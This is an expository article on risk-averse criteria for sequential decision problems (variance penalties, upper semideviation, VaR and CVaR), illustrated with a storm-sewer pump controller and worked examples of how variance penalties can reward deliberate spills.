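# Variance, upper semideviation and conditional value-at-risk as safety criteria for sequential decisions

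## Total cost over time and what its average leaves out

Risk-averse sequential decision-making is the study of how to choose a series of actions when their total cost is uncertain and bad outcomes matter more than an average would suggest. It is part of operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error), and many of its measures come from finance. Researchers in all three fields usually look for the plan with the lowest average total cost. This is a problem for safety because a plan that often goes slightly wrong can have the same average cost as one that occasionally goes terribly wrong.

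Alternatives to average cost have existed for about seventy years. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz weighed the mean return of an investment portfolio against its variance. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) dates the first control problems with exponential utility to 1972. This criterion inflates large costs before averaging them. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases, became possible to optimise only in the early 2000s.

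### Two tanks, a pump and a storm

Smith and Chapman study a system of two tanks that collect runoff during a storm, with an automated pump that can move water between them in either direction. At high water, both tanks spill into a combined sewer, an old type of pipe that carries rainwater and untreated sewage together and can overflow into rivers. Cities such as Toronto and San Francisco still use combined sewers. The storm lasts four hours, divided into 48 five-minute intervals. At the start of each interval, the controller reads the two water levels and sets the pump. Then a random amount of runoff arrives and the levels change. The cost of the interval is the volume that goes into the combined sewer, in hundreds of cubic feet.

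This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state and the cost of the step. The state x is the pair of water levels and the action u is the pump setting. A policy is a rule that picks an action at each step. It is memoryless if it looks only at the time and the current state, and history-dependent if it also uses the past. The total cost is

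Z = c(x_0, u_0) + c(x_1, u_1) + … + c(x_47, u_47) + c_48(x_48),

where the last term charges for the condition in which the system ends up. Z is a random number because the runoff is random, and its distribution depends on the policy. The same form fits very different problems. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of the field, give the treatment of blood cancer as an example: the cost of a step can be the drug dose, and the final cost the distance of the blood counts from their healthy range.

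Giving a policy memory greatly increases the size of the table needed to store it. Smith and Chapman round the water levels to a tenth of a foot, which leaves 3,976 possible states, so a memoryless policy needs 3,976 entries for each step. A policy that used the last three states would need an entry for each of some 63 billion combinations.

For the expected total cost nobody needs the bigger table. Write V_t(x) for the lowest expected cost from step t to the end, starting in state x. At the end only the final charge remains, so V_48(x) = c_48(x). For every earlier step,

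V_t(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + E[ V_{t+1}(next state) | x, u ] }.

This method, called dynamic programming, solves the last decision for every state, stores the answers, uses them to solve the decision before it, and continues back to the start. With three pump settings, solving the whole storm means computing about 570,000 short averages, which is trivial for a computer.

The recursion works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Halfway through the storm, the expected total is the amount already spilled plus the expected amount still to come. The pump's next action can't change the amount already spilled, so that amount doesn't affect the comparison between actions. By the definition of an MDP, the expected amount still to come depends only on the present water levels and the actions from now on.

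This argument fails if a nonlinear function is applied to the total before averaging. Suppose that one interval remains and that the operator cares only about the part of the total above 10. One pump setting spills 5 for certain, and another spills 0 or 8 with equal probability. If the total so far is 5, the certain setting brings it to exactly 10, with no excess, while the uncertain one has an average excess of 1.5. If the total so far is 10, the certain setting has an excess of 5 and the uncertain one an average excess of 4. The better setting differs between the two cases even if the water levels are identical, so the operator has to keep track of the accumulated cost as well as the water level.

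Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, treat the general case of risk measures (rules that turn the distribution of a random cost into one number) of the form "minimise E[f(Z)] over a parameter of f", a class that includes CVaR. Because f is nonlinear, the decomposition behind the ordinary recursion fails, and they restore it by adding the cost so far to the state. The best policy then depends on the past only through that one extra number. This is much better than 63 billion combinations, but the table still grows by a factor equal to the number of values the cost so far can take.

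### Four measures of a bad total

Suppose the designers of the pump controller must choose between two policies. Steady costs 10 or 14, each with probability 0.5. Gamble costs 10 with probability 0.95 and 40 with probability 0.05. Steady costs 12 on average and Gamble costs 11.5, so a designer who minimises expected cost installs Gamble and accepts a cost of 40 one time in twenty.

Variance is the average squared distance of the cost from its mean, E[(Z − E[Z])²]. Both outcomes of Steady are 2 away from the mean, so its variance is 4. Gamble's variance is 0.95 × 1.5² + 0.05 × 28.5² = 42.75, and nearly all of it comes from the rare outcome. Variance is measured in squared units of cost, so adding it to a mean requires choosing a weight.

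Upper semideviation is the average amount by which the cost exceeds its mean, counting the excess as zero when the cost is below the mean: E[max{Z − E[Z], 0}]. Steady's cost exceeds its mean by 2 half the time, so its upper semideviation is 1. Gamble's cost exceeds its mean by 28.5 one time in twenty, so its upper semideviation is 1.425. The gap between the policies is far smaller than under variance because the excesses are not squared.

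Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that the total exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

At α = 10%, this is 14 for Steady. For Gamble it is 10, because the cost exceeds 10 only 5% of the time, which is within the 10% allowed.

CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. The worst tenth of Gamble's storms consists half of storms that cost 40 and half of storms that cost 10, so its CVaR at 10% is 25. Steady's worst tenth all cost 14. The formula that covers every distribution is

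CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + (1/α) E[max{Z − s, 0}] },

and s = VaR_α(Z) attains the minimum. For Gamble it gives 10 + (0.05 × 30)/0.1 = 25.

A widely used simpler formula for CVaR is wrong for examples like this one. It takes the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives it in a footnote as the more intuitive reading. All of Gamble's outcomes are at least 10, its VaR, so the formula gives 11.5, the plain mean. Conditioning on costs strictly above the VaR gives 40, which is also wrong. As Smith and Chapman point out, the conditional reading needs a distribution without a jump at the VaR, and models with finitely many outcomes have jumps at every possible value. Some authors also label CVaR by the confidence level 1 − α, so a 90% CVaR in one paper is a 10% CVaR in another.

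| Measure of the total cost | Steady | Gamble | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 11.5 | Gamble |
| Variance | 4 | 42.75 | Steady |
| Upper semideviation | 1 | 1.425 | Steady |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 13 | 12.925 | Gamble |
| VaR at 10% | 14 | 10 | Gamble |
| CVaR at 10% | 14 | 25 | Steady |
| Worst case | 14 | 40 | Steady |

A designer can therefore adopt a risk measure and still choose Gamble. Steady has the lower semideviation, but if the designer adds the mean cost to the semideviation, Gamble scores slightly better, because its mean is 0.5 lower and its semideviation is only 0.425 higher.

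The VaR result is more troubling because VaR has no weight to adjust. VaR at 10% would still be 10 if the rare storm cost 40,000. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a starker example with two controllers. One costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2; the other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second. A cap on VaR limits only the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold. That is enough when every breach is equally bad, as in a planning model that treats all collisions alike. Sewage spills, however, vary in size, and Smith and Chapman report a belief that large, infrequent overflows do disproportionate ecological harm compared with small, frequent ones.

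### Coherence, in finance and in machinery

Examples can't settle which measure to use, since anyone can construct a pair of policies that a given measure ranks badly. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) instead proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called the measures that have them coherent. They were writing about the risk of financial positions. To apply the properties to robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a certification agency that requires a deposit before a machine goes into service, large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever happens. The machine's risk, ρ(Z), is the size of that deposit. An agency could require the same kind of deposit from a sewer utility.

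Monotonicity, the least controversial of the four properties, requires that ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) whenever Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one self-driving car costs less than another in both sunshine and rain, so the agency must not ask for a larger deposit for that car. In the tank system, a policy that spills less than another in every possible storm must not count as riskier. A controller built on a measure without this property may choose to spill more water.

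Translation equivariance requires that ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. If the city adds a known charge to every storm, the deposit rises by exactly that charge. Therefore ρ(Z − ρ(Z)) = 0, so ρ(Z) is the smallest fixed amount that, when subtracted from the cost, reduces the risk to zero. An engineer can use this amount as a design target, such as the size of a reserve of money or storage. Variance can't be used this way because adding or subtracting a fixed amount doesn't change it.

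The third property is positive homogeneity, ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0. Majumdar and Pavone interpret it as a change of units, as when a deposit is counted in cents instead of dollars and the number is a hundred times larger. The property is hard to object to under that interpretation, but the equation also applies to a system that spills twice as much in every storm. If large spills do disproportionate harm, the risk should then more than double. We can avoid this problem by measuring cost as harm, or as the money needed to repair it, before applying ρ, which is presumably why Majumdar and Pavone insist at the outset on monetary costs. Someone must then specify in the cost function how much worse a large spill is.

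Subadditivity, ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), means that two systems together need no larger a deposit than the two separately, because one may do well when the other does badly. VaR lacks this property. If three independent sites each run Gamble, each has a VaR of 10 at the 10% level, so separate assessments add up to 30. But the chance that at least one site has its bad storm is 14.3%, which is more than 10%, so the VaR of the combined cost is 60. A regulator who approved the sites one at a time would underestimate the VaR of the whole programme by half. The CVaR of the combined cost is about 62, below the 75 that three separate assessments give. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk, which Majumdar and Pavone cite as a sign of the influence of the theory of coherent measures.

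Subadditivity is also the hardest property to carry over from financial portfolios to machines. Majumdar and Pavone question whether low-level robot control needs the axiom at all. Their example is a humanoid robot whose cost adds penalties for tilting its torso and for letting its gaze wander. The robot can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what two separate deposits would be for. Wang and Chapman are more comfortable with the axiom and extend it from financial mergers to any network of interacting components, provided that the components are not adversaries. But the inequality compares the risk of the sum of two given costs with the sum of their separate risks. Connecting two real systems usually changes the costs themselves, and the axiom does not cover that change. For example, a pipe between two basins can relieve the fuller one, but it can also let a blockage in one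 flood the other.

CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms, while the sum of mean and variance fails even monotonicity. This is a limited argument for CVaR, because the plain average and the worst case also satisfy all four, so coherence rules out some bad measures but doesn't determine how cautious to be.

### Between the average and the worst case

Minimising the worst-case cost is the older alternative in engineering to minimising the average. The designer fixes a set of possible disturbances, assumes the most harmful ones will occur, and minimises the resulting cost. Wang and Chapman say the approach has been very successful in aerospace. They consider it suitable when engineers know the bounds on the disturbances with enough certainty, when those bounds don't shift unexpectedly, and when the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Its weakness is that it ignores probability. Steady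 has a worst-case cost of 14 and Gamble has one of 40, and these figures would be the same even if Gamble's bad storm came once in a million years.

Majumdar and Pavone use a car to illustrate the problems with planning for the average and planning for the worst case. A passenger would not be reassured to hear that the car does not crash on average, and a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot in a collapsed building. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path through the rubble, and a detour would delay help to the victim. It may get stuck if it chooses its route by the average.

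CVaR ranges from the mean at α = 1 to the worst case as α approaches zero. For Steady it is 14 for every α up to 50%. For Gamble it is 40 for α up to 5% and 10 + 1.5/α above that. The two are equal at α = 37.5%, so a designer who averages over a larger share of the worst storms prefers Gamble, and one who averages over a smaller share prefers Steady. Choosing α is therefore a safety decision, and stakeholders can debate in plain terms how large a share of bad storms should count.

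The range can also be seen another way, because every coherent measure of risk equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. The average uses only the modelled probabilities, while the worst case allows any others on the same outcomes. CVaR at level α lets an imaginary adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At 10%, the adversary can raise the chance of Gamble's bad storm from 5% to 50%, which again gives an expected cost of 25. A designer who distrusts the weather model may find this description more persuasive than the one about worst cases.

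A safety criterion for a sequential problem has to meet two demands. A computer must be able to optimise it over policies for a system of realistic size, and its value must correspond to the safety requirement, so that a regulator or an operator can tell what a given value permits. Wang and Chapman compare the common criteria on both counts. The mean, exponential utility and nested risk measures, which assess risk afresh at every step, all allow a recursion over the original states. The variance, semideviation, VaR and CVaR of the total cost in general do not. The order is nearly reversed for ease of interpretation. CVaR can be explained to a city council in one sentence, while the parameter of exponential utility has a simple interpretation only under an approximation, and Wang and Chapman consider nested measures hard to describe intuitively.

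## Penalising variance

A simple way to make a decision rule cautious is to charge for spread. The designer picks a weight λ above zero and looks for the policy with the lowest value of

E[Z] + λ Var(Z).

Gamble is still better than Steady at λ = 0.01 (11.93 against 12.04), but Steady is better at λ = 0.02 (12.08 against 12.36). The two tie at about λ = 0.013, where the penalty on Gamble's extra variance equals the half unit that Gamble saves on average.

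Markowitz's case for this trade-off begins by discarding any portfolio if another offers the same expected return with less variance, or a higher expected return with the same variance. The remaining portfolios form the efficient frontier, and λ is how much expected return the investor will give up to reduce variance by one unit. Mean and variance are also familiar and don't require much data. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) solves a four-period investment problem using only the riskless rate and the means and covariances of three risky returns, without estimating how heavy the tails are. If the total is normally distributed, the criterion ranks policies exactly as exponential utility does.

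Variance comes close to measuring the harm itself when a process needs uniformity for its own sake. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a machine that deposits material on a surface. The manufacturer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the components to resemble each other, so unusually thick and unusually thin coats are both faults. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) mentions energy grids, where surplus power is difficult to store.

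Variance is also easy to handle in linear systems. In the investment problem, next period's wealth is a linear function of present wealth and the amounts invested. Once the investor fixes a target for the mean, the criterion becomes a quadratic function of final wealth. Linear systems with quadratic costs are a standard problem in control engineering, and a known formula gives the best action as a linear function of the current state. This formula requires the total to be linear too. If the cost of each step were quadratic, squaring the total would produce fourth powers.

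### Why dynamic programming fails

Xia and Yu count a 1982 paper by Sobel among the pioneering works on variance in MDPs. Sobel studied discounted totals, in which the cost of each later step counts for less by a further factor β below 1, and gave formulas for their variance under a fixed policy. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derives a recursion of this kind. Write J(x) for the expected discounted cost from state x and σ²(x) for its variance. Then

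σ²(x) = E[(c + β J(next state) − J(x))²] + β² E[σ²(next state)].

The first term is the average squared surprise of the coming step, and the second is the variance from later steps. This recursion resembles the one for the mean, and a computer can solve it just as easily for any given policy.

Choosing the policy is harder. Xia notes that Sobel offered no algorithm for it. In 1989, Filar, Kallenberg and Lee studied the problem with a penalty on the variability of rewards. They described a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and obtained a non-convex program. A search on such a problem can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

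The second term in the identity Var(Z) = E[Z²] − (E[Z])² makes variance difficult to handle with dynamic programming. The first term is the expectation of a fixed function of the total cost, so dynamic programming works once the state includes the cost so far. The second term is the square of a mean that depends on the whole policy. Suppose the first hour of a storm has been dry. The effect of another spill on the variance depends on how far the resulting total lies from the mean, and the mean depends on what the controller would have done in all the wet storms that didn't happen. The computer therefore can't choose the best actions for the dry case without considering the wet ones, however detailed the state is.

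The difficulty disappears if every candidate policy has the same mean. J is then a known constant, and the recursion above becomes an ordinary dynamic program with a new step cost. Xia uses this to minimise variance among policies that share a prescribed mean from every starting state. Piribauer and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the policy with the least variance among those with the best mean. Variance therefore takes little computation to use as a tie-breaker. But using it only to break ties would never select Steady over Gamble, because Steady has a worse average cost.

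### Memory, coin tosses and hard puzzles

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a two-step example to show how much memory matters. They work with rewards instead of costs, which reverses the sign but leaves variance unchanged. At the first step, the decision maker either stops with nothing or accepts a random reward, equally likely to be 0 or 1. After accepting, the decision maker chooses a guaranteed second reward of 0 or 1. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping its variance at zero.

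A memoryless policy can't base its second action on the first reward. Its second reward is therefore independent of the first and can't cancel the first reward's variance of 0.25, so the policy has to stop at once and earn 0. A policy with memory can take 1 at the second step if it received 0 at the first, and 0 if it received 1, so its total is always 1.

Randomness can also help if the designer caps the variance instead of penalising it. Under a cap of 10, Steady is acceptable and Gamble isn't. But a controller that runs Gamble with probability 0.15 and Steady otherwise also stays under the cap, and its mean cost is slightly lower than Steady's. Piribauer and colleagues show that mixing two policies with probabilities p and 1 − p produces the weighted average of their variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference of their means. Under a penalty with a fixed λ, a mixture therefore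 never beats the better of the two policies. This gives a safety regulator a reason to prefer the penalty, since choosing at random between a safe controller and a dangerous one would be hard to defend.

Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this using a version of SUBSET SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn any such list into an MDP. With probability one half, the process ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise it passes through one state for each number r on the list, and in each state the policy chooses a reward of +r or −r.

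Because of the early exit, half of all runs end with a total of 0, so the variance can be zero only if the other half also end at 0. That requires the numbers with a plus sign to have the same sum as the numbers with a minus sign. The policy +3, +5, −8 achieves this for the list 3, 5, 8, but no choice of signs does for 3, 5, 9, where the lowest possible variance is 0.25. An algorithm that could determine whether an MDP has a zero-variance policy would therefore solve the puzzle. This makes the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems with no known fast method.

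The hardness depends on large numbers, however. If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total over T steps can take at most 2KT + 1 values, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis include the reward so far in the state. Their unknowns are the probabilities of being in each augmented state and taking each action at each time. These probabilities obey linear equations, and both E[Z] and E[Z²] are linear in them. Once the designer fixes the mean, its square is a constant, and minimising the variance becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve.

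The running time is polynomial in K, whereas a fast algorithm's would be polynomial in the number of digits of K, so the method is called pseudopolynomial. It is exact only for a fixed mean. For the more natural requirement that the mean be at least some value, Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range of means into a fine grid, solve a linear program for each cell, and approximate the frontier as closely as the designer wishes. An engineer who is willing to round spill volumes can thus get around the NP-hardness, but needs a bigger table.

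Forbidding memory shrinks the table but makes the search harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard for memoryless policies, so it stays hard even when all the numbers are small, and rounding them no longer helps. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in which each statement must be either true or false. A memoryless policy must act the same way in a given state however that state was reached, which corresponds to giving each statement the same truth value throughout the puzzle.

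A fixed number of steps also keeps the problem manageable. Piribauer and colleagues study non-negative rewards that accumulate until the system reaches a goal, however long that takes. They prove that deciding whether some policy's mean minus λ times its variance reaches a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard. Unlike NP-hardness, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without assuming an unproved conjecture. Their proof uses the same kind of early exit as Mannor and Tsitsiklis's, applied to the question of whether a policy can make the total reward equal a given number every time.

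They also give an exponential-space algorithm. It works because the policy has to track the accumulated reward only up to a computable bound, the saturation point, and can ignore it afterwards. The bound can be exponentially large, and the argument fails if rewards can be negative as well as positive.

### Spilling on purpose

A more serious problem with variance than computation is that penalising it can favour a policy that is never better and sometimes worse. Suppose that one policy spills 12 in a storm with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, because one storm in ten fades before the tanks fill. The mean is 10.8 and the variance 12.96, so at λ = 0.1 the score is 12.096. A second policy that spills 12 in every storm has no variance and gets a better score of 12, although it spills 12 unnecessarily in one storm in ten. The criterion therefore violates monotonicity and is not a coherent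 risk measure.

An optimiser will act on this preference if the system allows it. If the pump controller can release either 12 units or nothing when a storm fades, the best policy under this criterion releases all 12. If it can choose the amount, the best policy releases about 6.4 units, which lowers the score to 11.72.

If an outcome has probability p and cost z, increasing z raises the mean at the rate p and changes the variance at the rate 2p(z − E[Z]). Raising this cost therefore lowers the score whenever z is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean. At λ = 0.1 this margin is 5, so the policy makes the mild storm worse until its cost is only 5 below the mean.

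Mannor and Tsitsiklis's two-step example has the same defect. The policy with memory turns down a reward of 1 whenever it has already received 1. Always taking the second reward would earn 1 or 2, which is never less than the 1 that this policy guarantees. Mannor and Tsitsiklis acknowledge the general problem that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

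Piribauer and colleagues analyse a longer example. A process accumulates a reward of n with probability 1/2^(n+1), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and then offers one more unit for free. The table compares policies that accept the extra unit only when the accumulated reward is low. It uses λ = 1, and higher scores are better.

| When the policy accepts the extra unit | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
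|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| At 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| At 0 or 1 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| At 0, 1 or 2 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| Always | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best policy in this family refuses the free unit as soon as it has 2, which happens in a quarter of all runs. Piribauer and colleagues prove more generally that, above the saturation point, every optimal policy keeps its expected further reward as low as possible. In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024), Baier, Piribauer and Starke consider this a conceptual flaw, because risk aversion should make very poor outcomes rare without discouraging further gains in runs that are already going well. They examine semivariance and absolute deviations as possible replacements.

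Piribauer and colleagues note that the saturation point works in the same way when the aim is to minimise a cost, but it is then harmless. Once a large cost has accumulated, the best policy keeps further cost as low as possible. The perverse behaviour occurs instead when the accumulated cost is low, so a sewer controller that penalises variance would behave badly in a mild storm, even though it would behave sensibly in a disaster.

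This matters more when an unusually low cost is welcome. Holding back after a generous start is right for the coating machine but indefensible for sewage, injuries or drug doses.

A designer can prevent the behaviour by keeping λ small. If the possible totals span a range of M, no outcome lies more than M below the mean, so any λ up to 1/(2M) restores monotonicity. The totals for Steady and Gamble range from 10 to 40, so the limit is 1/60, or about 0.017. Steady becomes the preferred choice at 0.013, just below this limit, so there is a safe weight that selects it. But the limit also restricts how cautious the designer can be, because the variance of a cost with range M is at most M²/4, which makes the penalty at most M/8.

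### Guessing the mean

Defenders of the criterion have made the most progress on computation. Xia and Yu start from the fact that Var(Z) is the smallest value of E[(Z − y)²] over all numbers y, and that the minimum occurs at y = E[Z]. In terms of costs, the problem becomes

min over y of { min over policies of E[Z + λ(Z − y)²] }.

Fixing a guess y removes the squared mean, so dynamic programming can solve the inner problem on the enlarged state. Xia and Yu then alternate between the two levels. They set y to the current policy's mean, solve the inner problem for a new policy, and repeat until nothing changes. Each change of policy improves the score, and with finitely many states and actions the procedure stops after finitely many rounds.

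The procedure may stop at a suboptimal choice. Suppose that an operator can choose between a certain cost of 12 and a certain cost of 0, with λ = 0.1 and a first guess of y = 12. The cost of 12 scores 12, while the cost of 0 scores 0.1 × 144 = 14.4 because the formula penalises its squared distance from y. The procedure therefore keeps the cost of 12. With a first guess of y = 0, it would have selected the cost of 0.

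Xia and Yu prove that such traps can't occur if the states and actions form continuous, convex ranges and the dynamics and rewards are linear. In the example, the trap would disappear if the operator could choose any cost from 0 to 12, because the guesses would move from 12 to 7, then to 2, then to 0.

Their numerical tests fit the theory. In the investment problem, five different first guesses all led to the known optimum. In a queueing problem with linear dynamics, the method always found the same answer as an exhaustive search over y. The third test was an inventory problem with ten periods and room for ten items, which doesn't meet the linearity condition. The method always found the best policy when the initial stock was four items or fewer, but from larger stocks some first guesses led to inferior solutions. These solutions scored close to the best, so Xia and Yu suggest that a local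 optimum is often good enough in practice. One inventory model is weak evidence for that, given how badly the method can do with two actions. Trying several first guesses lowers the risk of a poor local optimum and takes little extra computation. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's grid avoids the problem altogether but needs many more computations.

None of this affects the objection about monotonicity. A better algorithm for the same criterion only finds the deliberate spill more reliably.

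### Penalising the variance of each step

Another response is to penalise variation in reward between individual steps rather than variation in the total between runs. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) introduces reward volatility, the variance of single-step rewards across the states that a policy visits, and proposes a learning algorithm that trades it off against the expected total.

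This makes the computation easier. Volatility still contains the square of a mean, but the same trick of guessing y works, and for a fixed y the penalised cost of a step is c + λ(c − y)². These costs add up over time, so dynamic programming works on the original states and the controller doesn't need to track the cost so far.

But the two variances can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy always costs 0 in the first step and 10 in the second. Its total is always 10, so the variance of the total is zero, but its step costs have a variance of 25. Another policy costs 4 in both steps or 6 in both steps, with equal probability. Its total is 8 or 12, with a variance of 4, while its step costs have a variance of 1. The second policy has much lower volatility, although it is the only one whose total is uncertain.

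*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* also shows that rescaled volatility is an upper bound on the variance of the total, so a policy with very low volatility can't have a highly variable total. The bound can be loose. For undiscounted costs over T steps, the variance of the total is at most T² times the variance of the step costs, a factor of 2,304 for the storm's 48 intervals.

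Volatility suits systems that must run smoothly at every moment. It is a poor match for sewage in a river, where the harm depends on how much accumulates over the storm. It also keeps the defect of the original criterion, because it penalises an interval with no spill for being below average. With a large enough λ, a controller would still have an incentive to spill when it could have spilled nothing.

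## Penalising only costs above the mean

Variance treats an unusually mild storm as a deviation, so a controller that minimises it may spill on purpose. The natural remedy is to stop counting mild storms. The criterion becomes

E[Z] + κ E[max{Z − E[Z], 0}],

the mean plus a weight κ times the upper semideviation. Markowitz had a similar idea. Baier and colleagues credit him with bringing the semivariance into portfolio theory, a version of variance that counts only deviations on the bad side of the mean.

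The criterion also comes in a version of order p, for any p ≥ 1. It raises each excess to the power p, averages, and takes the p-th root at the end:

E[Z] + κ (E[max{Z − E[Z], 0}^p])^(1/p).

Order 1 gives the original formula, and higher orders give more influence to the largest excesses. Taking the root puts the penalty in the same units as the cost, so κ has no units and stays the same if someone measures the spill in gallons instead of cubic feet, whereas the weight on a variance would have to change.

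### How cautious each order is

*Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015), which reapplies the measure at every step, lists it as coherent for every order and every κ from 0 to 1. Within that range, order 1 is only mildly cautious. Steady scores 12 + κ and Gamble scores 11.5 + 1.425κ, so Steady has the lower score only if κ is above about 1.18. No κ from 0 to 1 therefore selects Steady.

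We can see why by imagining an adversary who changes the probabilities. At order 1, the adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1 + κ, and κ is at most 1, so a rare disaster never counts more than double. At κ = 1, the adversary can raise the chance of Gamble's bad storm from 5% to 9.75%, compared with 50% under CVaR at the 10% level.

Order 2 penalises rare, large costs much more heavily than order 1. At κ = 1, Steady scores 13.41 and Gamble scores 17.87, which would be Gamble's mean cost if the bad storm came 26% of the time. Steady has the better score at any κ above about 0.1. A designer who worries about rare, large spills should therefore choose the order before tuning the weight κ.

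At order 1, penalising only costs above the mean ranks policies the same way as penalising all deviations with half the weight. Deviations from the mean average out to zero, so costs above the mean contribute exactly as much to the mean absolute deviation, E[|Z − E[Z]|], as costs below it. The upper semideviation is therefore always half of the mean absolute deviation, and its improvement over variance comes from not squaring the deviations. At higher orders the two contributions are generally unequal, so ignoring costs below the mean can change the ranking.

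### Agreement with stochastic dominance

The best theoretical argument for the criterion is that it agrees with stochastic dominance, a way of comparing random costs without choosing a risk measure at all. A cost X dominates a cost Y (in the second-order sense, the relevant one here) if

E[max{X − t, 0}] ≤ E[max{Y − t, 0}] for every threshold t.

Equivalently, X has no more expected harm than Y under every harm function that rises with cost at a rate that never falls. Every risk-averse person, however strong their aversion, would then accept X over Y. A policy dominates another if it spills less in every storm, or if it has the same mean but less spread.

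The rule requires agreement at every threshold, so it often can't rank two options. Steady has a higher mean cost than Gamble, so it fails the test at low thresholds and doesn't dominate Gamble. Gamble doesn't dominate Steady either, because at t = 14 its average excess is 1.3 and Steady's is zero.

*From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) compares stochastic dominance with criteria that add a risk term to the mean. Stochastic dominance rests on axioms about risk-averse preferences but offers no convenient way to compute an answer. Mean-risk criteria are easy to understand and use but can't represent every risk-averse preference, and they can contradict dominance when the risk term is variance. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2000) shows that if the risk term is instead a semideviation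 with no more weight than the mean, the criterion selects solutions that no available alternative dominates.

At order 1, the semideviation is the average excess over the mean. Suppose that X dominates Y and that its mean is lower by d. Lowering a threshold by d raises the average excess over it by at most d, so X's semideviation is at most d more than its average excess over Y's mean. Because X dominates Y, its average excess over Y's mean is no larger than Y's semideviation. X's mean is therefore d lower than Y's and its semideviation is at most d higher, so with κ ≤ 1 X can't have the worse score.

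This guarantee only rules out obvious mistakes. It doesn't help with a choice like the one between Steady and Gamble, where neither option dominates the other. The plain average provides the same guarantee.

### Why the weight stops at 1

When κ is above 1, the criterion can again favour deliberate spilling. The earlier policy, which spills 12 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, has a mean of 10.8. Its spill exceeds the mean by 1.2 with probability 0.9, so its upper semideviation is 1.08. A policy that spills 12 in every storm has no deviation and scores 12 for any κ. The earlier policy scores 11.88 at κ = 1, which is better, but 12.96 at κ = 2, which is worse.

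When the mild storm, which has probability q, costs δ less, the mean falls by qδ, so every cost above the mean exceeds it by qδ more. The semideviation therefore rises by qδ times the probability of being above the mean. That probability is below 1, so the fall in the mean outweighs the increase in the penalty whenever κ ≤ 1. In this example, the penalty increases by more than the mean falls once κ is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the mild storm came only once in a hundred, the limit would be about 1.01. A weight κ that is safe in every problem can't be above 1.

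The order-1 penalty is linear, so the misbehaviour is all-or-nothing, unlike the partial spill under a variance penalty. At κ = 2, each extra unit the controller releases improves its score by 0.08, so it releases all 12.

### After a run of good luck

In a process with many steps, a policy can respond to good luck as it arrives. Baier and colleagues ask which penalties let a policy keep earning as much reward as it can after good luck. They work with rewards that are never negative and add up until the process ends, and they penalise totals below the mean. If we treat each reward as a saving off a fixed bill, a total saving below the mean is a total cost above the mean.

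A surprising result is that penalising the semivariance, E[max{Z − E[Z], 0}²], without the square root, can make it optimal to forgo a free saving. Suppose a process saves nothing with probability 1/2, 20 with probability 1/4, 40 with probability 1/8, and so on, and a run that has already saved 40 or more can save one more unit for free. If such a run has probability q, taking the unit raises the average saving by q. The runs that saved nothing were already at least 20 below the average, so their squared distance from it grows by at least 40q. These runs have probability 1/2, so the semivariance grows by at least 20q. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty rises by at least 2q for a gain of q, so the best policy does not take the unit.

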